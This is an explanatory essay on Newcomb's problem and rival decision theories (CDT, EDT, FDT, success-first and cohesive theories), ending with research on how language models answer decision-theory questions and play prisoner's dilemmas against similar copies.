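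Spencer has since added a first stage to the story. You can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and face the envelope and boxes. Causalists expect that in Room 2 they would take a box and probably get nothing, so they choose the $35 when they could have entered Room 2 and taken the $40 envelope. This objection and Gallow's both arise because CDT counts correlations when it evaluates a future choice but ignores them when it evaluates a present one. Solomon's cautious causalist would take the envelope, and so enters Room 2. Solomon admits that causalists who reject risk-aversion can't use this defence.

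In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine Newcomb's problem with this one to show how hard it is to find a theory that permits taking both boxes in the first and the envelope in the second. You can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40, or pay $20 for the same envelope. One predictor has divided $200 between the boxes to frustrate anyone who takes a box, with $100 in each if you were going to end up with the envelope. Another has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if she expected you to pay.

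With perfect predictors, paying is worth $60 on EDT, taking the envelope for free is worth $40, and taking either box is worth nothing. On CDT, one of the boxes is always better than the free envelope by at least $60. Someone with both intuitions should presumably take the free envelope, but neither theory ranks it best, and nor does any weighted average of the two. The compromise theories that Gallow and Spencer had proposed don't recommend it either, since Gallow's favours the boxes and Spencer's favours paying.

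A predictor who tries to frustrate you resembles an opponent in a game. According to Spencer, Robert Stalnaker's chapter explores the causal structure of game theory and how it might help explain unstable problems. When two players move at the same time, neither can affect the other's move, but each has beliefs about how the other will reason. A penalty-taker wants to shoot to the side away from the goalkeeper's dive, so neither side is a stable choice against a keeper who can anticipate it. Brian Skyrms, whose work Armendt draws on, connected step-by-step deliberation with the equilibria of such games.

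Lu defends causal decision theory (CDT) with an example about penalty kicks. The kicker can use a gadget that randomises the shot but leaves a small scar. The gadget is worth using against a keeper who reads the kicker's movements during the shot. If the keeper has already chosen a side, Lu thinks the gadget leaves a scar without improving the chance of scoring.

### Sorry to have taken both boxes

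In the story of Death, you will regret your choice whichever city you go to. A two-boxer does not regret hers, since one-boxing would have cost her $1,000. She is still sorry to learn that she has two-boxed, because it means the opaque box is probably empty.

Melissa Fusco examines this change of attitude in her chapter of the book, *Epistemic Time Bias in Newcomb's Problem* (2018). Gallow reports that she uses examples to give the causalist's two preferences practical consequences, and then defends the bias. According to Spencer, she also argues that EDT has a time bias, so evidentialists can't simply claim to be the consistent ones. The causalist's attitude might be reasonable because before you choose, you can still add $1,000 to whatever you are going to get, but afterwards you can only find out how much it is.

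### How an evidentialist might take both boxes

José Luis Bermúdez argues that an ideal agent already has the evidence that the act would supply. The probability of a state given the act, Pr(S | A), then equals Pr(S), so EDT's formula gives the same result as CDT's. If, after your enquiries, you are 30% confident that the million is there whichever choice you make, EDT values one box at $300,000 and both at $301,000.

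The statistician Radford Neal discusses a case of this kind in *When to take one box, when to take two*. The predictor has asked one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. So she can work out that the opaque box is empty, and she learns nothing more from her choice.

Bermúdez's argument is close to Eells's "tickle defence" of smoking in the lesion case. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) applies that defence to Newcomb's problem. To the extent that you know your own beliefs and desires, you know everything the predictor could have used, so you know the prediction. As Gallow notes, Eells meant this as a defence of EDT, not as an argument that Newcomb problems don't exist.

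Few people know their own minds so completely. In Huttegger's version, the chooser gains the relevant knowledge by deliberating, much as Joyce's chooser does, and becomes more and more confident that the state of the world doesn't depend on the act. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eells's later "metatickle" defence and a similar proposal by Richard Jeffrey push the probability of one-boxing to zero, so that the evidentialist two-boxes.

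These arguments have to remove almost all the evidence the act provides. With the usual payoffs, EDT still recommends one box if one-boxing raises your confidence in the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, resists the conclusion that the two theories agree. He argues that deliberating people are free to believe what they like about their own actions, and that Newcomb problems are therefore genuine counterexamples to EDT.

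Bermúdez ends his chapter with a challenge to describe a complete, realistic case in which a rational person would still treat the choice as evidence. Neal responds with a predictor who sorts people into groups. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. She predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 14% of the larger one. She is right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, which is easily enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

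A participant who knew her own group and these rates would learn nothing from her choice. One who didn't know them could treat her choice as evidence about which group she was in. So whether Neal has met the challenge depends partly on whether this information counts as readily available. Neal thinks that taking both boxes is right in such cases, but makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, who would have to simulate your thoughts. If an accurate simulation of a mind is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends one-boxing too.

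### Is your choice an intervention?

Reuben Stern models the problem with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. On the usual picture, an earlier state of your brain causes both the prediction and your choice, and the prediction causes the contents of the box. Your choice and the contents are correlated because they share a cause. An intervention sets a variable from outside and so removes the arrows that lead into it. If your choice is an intervention, it is not evidence about the prediction, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Otherwise, the correlation remains and EDT recommends taking only one.

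Stern concludes that evidentialists and causalists disagree about the nature of choice, not the principles of rationality. He also suggests that, to the extent that the norms of rational choice apply to you, nobody can predict what you will do. The predictor's excellent record doesn't rule this out, because you may be one of the rare exceptions.

Gallow accepts that predictability matters to an evidentialist but points out that it doesn't matter to a causalist, for whom two-boxing dominates either way. The two could therefore agree that the choice is predictable and still disagree about what to do. An evidentialist would also need to be extremely sure that she was an exception before taking both boxes. Suppose she is 99% confident that her choice is an intervention, whichever option she takes. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the remaining 1% chance still means that one-boxing gains her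 about $9,800 in expected winnings, against the $1,000 she gives up.

### Which problem are they discussing?

As Gallow observes, the contributors define Newcomb's problem in incompatible ways, which also creates a difficulty for Stern's proposal. Joyce's first condition is that you are certain you will perform an act if and only if your brain was earlier in the matching state. Someone who agrees with Stern that the choice may be unpredictable doesn't meet this condition, so Stern's chooser is not facing Newcomb's problem as Joyce defines it.

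Later authors define Newcomb problems differently. Neal finds Joyce's references to brain states too restrictive, since a predictor might rely on your age or the courses you have taken. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) counts a problem as "Newcomblike" whenever your action provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effects. Authors also disagree about how accurate the predictor must be. Nozick thought everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal expects many people would still take one.

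## Judging decision rules instead of single choices

Spencer notes that most contributors to the volume take rationality to apply primarily to choices. But two contributors consider applying it to the rules or dispositions behind our choices. On that view, following a good rule could be rational even when it means giving up $1,000.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theorists to drug researchers. A researcher varies the drug, holds everything else fixed and sees how many patients recover. Greene thinks a decision theorist should do the same with ways of deciding and see how much value results, although thought experiments can replace real trials. He takes this approach from Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Game theory gives no reason to prefer either side, so a player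 who relied on it would pick at random and win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is rational, whatever its justification.

In Newcomb's problem, the result of the experiment depends on what you vary. If you vary the act, you have to hold the prediction fixed, and taking both boxes gets everyone an extra $1,000. If you vary the decision theory, the predictions change too. People whose theory recommends one box then usually get $1,000,000, and the others usually get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks a one-boxer can agree with CDT that causation matters. The dispute is over whether to test acts or theories.

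### When you can see the money

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Gibbard and Harper discussed, you see what is in both boxes before you choose. One-boxing then gives you no new evidence about the contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. A good predictor foresees that followers of either theory will do so and leaves out the million. Someone who would take one box whatever she saw would usually see the million. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she averages $990,000, although one time in a hundred she sees an empty box, refuses the $1,000 and gets nothing.

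One-boxers of this kind can therefore ask evidentialists "why ain'cha rich?" The philosopher Frank Arntzenius called such one-boxers "insane". Greene observes that many of them work in fields related to artificial intelligence, and thinks their view makes sense once you see that they are comparing theories.

| | Classic problem | Transparent problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
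| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Abstain, unless the tickle defence works |
| Success-first theory | One box | One box | Smoke |

Greene argues for smoking on the grounds that neither your choice nor your decision theory affects whether you have the lesion. People who follow a theory that forbids smoking give up some pleasure without preventing any cancer. If your theory did affect whether you had the lesion, the case would be an ordinary Newcomb problem.

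### What makes a test fair

Greene sets three conditions for a fair test of an idealised decision theory:

- **Accurate beliefs.** The users' probabilities match the real chances. Nozick's original story says only that you are confident in the predictor, which doesn't imply that one-boxers get rich. Anyone who says that they do is already assuming that the confidence is justified.
- **Unlimited reasoning.** Nobody does badly because the calculation was too hard or too slow.
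- **No rewards or penalties for the theory itself.** A demon who kills everyone who uses CDT tells us nothing about CDT, just as you can't discredit a flu drug by poisoning the patients who take it.

The third condition also gives Greene a reply to the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor pays people for being likely to one-box, whatever theory leads them to do it. Causalists may believe that one-boxing is irrational, but the predictor doesn't pay people for being irrational. Greene thinks causalists should accept that rational people end up worse off.

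A causalist can accept this and still take both boxes. She can say that becoming a one-boxer before the prediction may be beneficial, but that this doesn't make one-boxing the right act afterwards. Greene answers that rationality shouldn't be a handicap among people with equal abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck. Many people will find that plausible, but no experiment of Greene's kind could establish it, because someone must first decide what the experiment will vary. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every fair test, so a theory's success depends on which problems its users face.

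### Knowingly choosing the worst option

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, raises a similar question without a predictor of choices. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will have the money before the time comes to drink, and you may keep it even if you change your mind, so you will have no reason to drink. If you can see this tonight, you can't sincerely intend to drink and won't get the money, whereas someone who really would drink gets it.

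Andreou asks whether it can ever be rational to choose an option you know for certain to be your worst. Spencer reports that the chapter uses Newcomb's problem, the toxin puzzle, Andreou's own "Newxin" puzzle and Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who keeps accepting money for tiny increases in pain until the pain is unbearable. Someone who drinks the toxin, or takes only one box when they can see the money, knowingly chooses their worst option. Spencer adds that ordinary one-boxing arguably counts too, since you know that taking both boxes would pay more, even though you don't know how much either choice would pay.

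### Plans, resolutions and strategies

Greene examines three earlier theories that tie present choices to what would have been best in advance. In Greene's paraphrase, David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that you should perform an act if it belongs to a plan that was best to follow at some earlier time. Under this rule, you should drink the toxin. In Newcomb's problem, you should take one box if the earlier time was before the prediction and both boxes if it was after, but Gauthier doesn't specify the time.

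Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" (1990) looks back to the moment when she actually made a resolution. This works for the toxin puzzle, because you hear the offer before midnight. But people in Newcomb's problem usually learn about the predictor only when they see the boxes. They have made no resolution by then, so under McClennen's theory they should take both boxes.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, therefore replaces actual commitments with hypothetical ones. The paper begins with a puzzle by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on without end. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so she takes each one and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Arntzenius,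 Elga and Hawthorne blamed Eve's inability to bind herself in advance. Meacham replies that this shows only that she would do better in a situation where she could bind herself, and that we should judge a theory by what it recommends in the situation she is actually in.

Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" tells you to do what you would have bound yourself to do. It ranks strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem you could face:

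Value of a strategy = Σ ic(w : strategy) × u(w)

Here u(w) is the value to you of a possible world w, and ic(w : strategy) is how likely w is, by your initial credences, supposing that you follow the strategy. Meacham prefers to read "initial credences" as "ur-priors", the credences you ought to have with no evidence. You then do whatever the best strategy prescribes for your present problem. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, you need no foresight or willpower.

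Meacham leaves open whether "supposing" is causal or evidential. Greene argues that it must be causal, or the theory will forbid smoking in the lesion case. But suppose the prediction is at noon on 1 July 2017. A one-boxing strategy can bring about the million only if that moment is still to come. The agent therefore has to judge whether she is located before or after that moment using only her ur-priors, which contain no evidence about the date.

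Even a definite answer wouldn't solve the problem. Let q be the probability that the prediction is still to come. With a near-perfect predictor, a one-boxing strategy gains about q × $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000, so it is better only if q is above 0.001. If the prediction is early enough, q falls below 0.001 and the theory recommends taking both boxes, although people with a one-boxing theory would still end up richer. Meacham acknowledges other odd results, such as that the theory can recommend that an alcoholic go to a bar when she expects to drink there.

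### Functional decision theory

Greene suggests that functional decision theory (FDT) might solve the problem about dates. He cites two then-unpublished papers on FDT, one by Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein and one by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and thanks Soares and Levinstein for comments. This is the volume's direct link to agent foundations, the study of the principles of rational agency aimed at making AI safe. FDT grew out of Yudkowsky's 2010 timeless decision theory. Under both theories, agents should choose as if they were settling the output of the abstract computation they carry out.

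Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain FDT with the kind of causal graph that Stern uses. CDT evaluates an act by imagining an intervention on the act itself. FDT imagines an intervention on the output of your decision procedure:

FDT value of A = Σ Pr(S | do(output = A)) × V(S & A)

In Newcomb's problem, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Your procedure's output settles what you do. It also settles what the predictor expects, if she predicts you by modelling how you decide.
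2. If the output were "one box", she would very probably have expected that, and the million would be there.
3. If the output were "both boxes", she would very probably have expected that, and the opaque box would be empty.
4. So one-boxing is better.

Your act and the prediction match because both depend on the same computation, just as two calculators give the same answer to a sum. Your act doesn't cause the prediction. The shared dependence doesn't rely on when either happens, so an FDT agent needn't ask whether the predictor has already acted. If the predictor looked only at eye colour, the prediction wouldn't depend on your decision procedure, and FDT would recommend taking both boxes.

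FDT often agrees with EDT, but they differ in a blackmail case. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor writes to you only if the house is clean and you will pay her $1,000 on reading the letter, or it is infested and you won't. If the letter arrives, someone following EDT pays, because paying is proof that the house is clean. Someone following FDT refuses, because the decision affects only whether the letter comes. If one house in a hundred has termites, the average loss is $10,990 for people who would pay and $10,000 for people who would refuse.

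Levinstein and Soares also apply FDT to the story of Death, in a version where Death predicts perfectly, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and you value your life at $1,000. At equilibrium, Joyce's version of CDT permits you to pay, although you know that you will die either way. On FDT, your destination and Death's both depend on your decision procedure, so you stay in Damascus and save the dollar.

A causalist might attribute this to Joyce's treatment of ties, so Levinstein and Soares add a third option that CDT always rejects, which is to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you will meet the gods, which makes the trip worth $500 after costs.

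| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Either city causally dominates Olympus. But Death will be wherever you go, so you can only get $0 in either city or $500 on Olympus. FDT and EDT therefore recommend climbing Olympus.

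### Objections to FDT

FDT's main unsolved problem is how to imagine a fixed computation with a different output. Suppose that your procedure, given your beliefs and desires, outputs "one box". It could no more have output "both boxes" from the same inputs than 7 + 5 could have been 13. Yet to assess two-boxing, you have to say what else would be true if it had. Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody has a full theory of such suppositions, or of how similar two procedures must be for their outputs to vary together, but they say the right answers are clear in the cases they discuss. The answers may be clear for an exact copy of you, but they are less obvious for a psychologist with a good track record.

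FDT also fits Greene's approach less neatly than the suggestion implies. If the prediction was made before you were born, your decision theory can't have influenced it, so Greene says the case doesn't test your theory. Levinstein and Soares say the prediction still depends on what you decide. FDT avoids Meacham's question about the date by dropping the causal requirement behind it, but Greene's experiments depend on that requirement.

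The philosopher William MacAskill published the best-known counterexample to FDT in 2019. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box only because she expected you to take the right one, and she left a note telling you so. Under FDT, you should still take the left box, because people with that policy save $100 and almost never find a bomb. This is the transparent Newcomb problem with a much worse outcome for the rare person the predictor gets wrong.

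Barnett argues in an Oxford student thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, that CDT, EDT and FDT all misdescribe the link between choice and outcome. Barnett's alternative keeps CDT's causal reasoning but applies it to whole policies. It sometimes requires an agent to disregard what she has observed. Barnett considers this essential if she is to take predictors and simulations into account, and an advantage when she needs to give reliable assurances.

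One-boxing may also follow from CDT itself, as Neal argues in *When to take one box, when to take two* for people who might be the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines how far suitable beliefs about who and where you are can make CDT recommend the policy that was best in advance. But if a tiny change in your policy can produce a sudden jump in how the world responds, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs of this kind lead CDT to the best policy.

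### Selling boxes to a causalist

In Newcomb's problem, causalists miss out on a fortune but don't lose their own money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet that costs them money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she expected you not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

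Whichever box you buy has a 25% chance of holding the $3, so you should expect to lose $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. But under CDT, you value the boxes using your probabilities from before you choose. Since the seller expected you to buy at most one box, at least one of them contains money. Your probabilities for the two boxes must add up to at least 100%, so one box must have at least a 50% chance. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so you should buy.

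The seller can also make the loss certain. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causalist treats her own future purchase like any other event, so she expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday and pays the $0.20 to avoid that loss. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

The argument resembles Spencer's Frustrating Boxes, except that here somebody else gains the money the causalist loses, so people have a reason to set up the situation. The seller can profit with any predictive accuracy above 50% by adjusting the prize. At 55% accuracy and a $2.10 prize, the causalist expects to gain at least 5 cents by buying a box but loses about 5 cents on average. She could toss a coin to be less predictable, but CDT never strictly prefers doing so, and a seller who can see her tossing it can empty the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a computer program may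 have no way to be unpredictable to a seller who knows its code.

### Asking language models

Researchers now put Newcomb-like questions to AI systems, which may have to deal with copies of themselves. Epoch AI describes DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and test understanding, while the other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to favour EDT, a trend that Oesterheld and colleagues had reported earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment.

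A model whose answers favour EDT over CDT may still be answering as FDT recommends. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* examines the questions on which the answers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. EDT and FDT gave the same answer to 13 of these questions and different answers to only 2. The smoking lesion helps to separate the theories, and *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that the major models of early 2026 one-box and smoke. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to another puzzle, Sleeping Beauty.) FDT and Greene's approach recommend both choices, but an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence would also make them.

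Kundu and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma to test models' choices instead of their opinions. Each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. EDT and FDT recommend cooperating against an exact copy of yourself, while CDT recommends defecting. The researchers told each of nine models how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level.

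With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, and some of its answers used the causalist argument that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and never cooperated at 100%.

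In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever the common good, which suggests that many treated their choice as evidence about the other player's. But three models also cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable, and in later tests Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some of the cooperation may therefore come from the mere mention of similarity.
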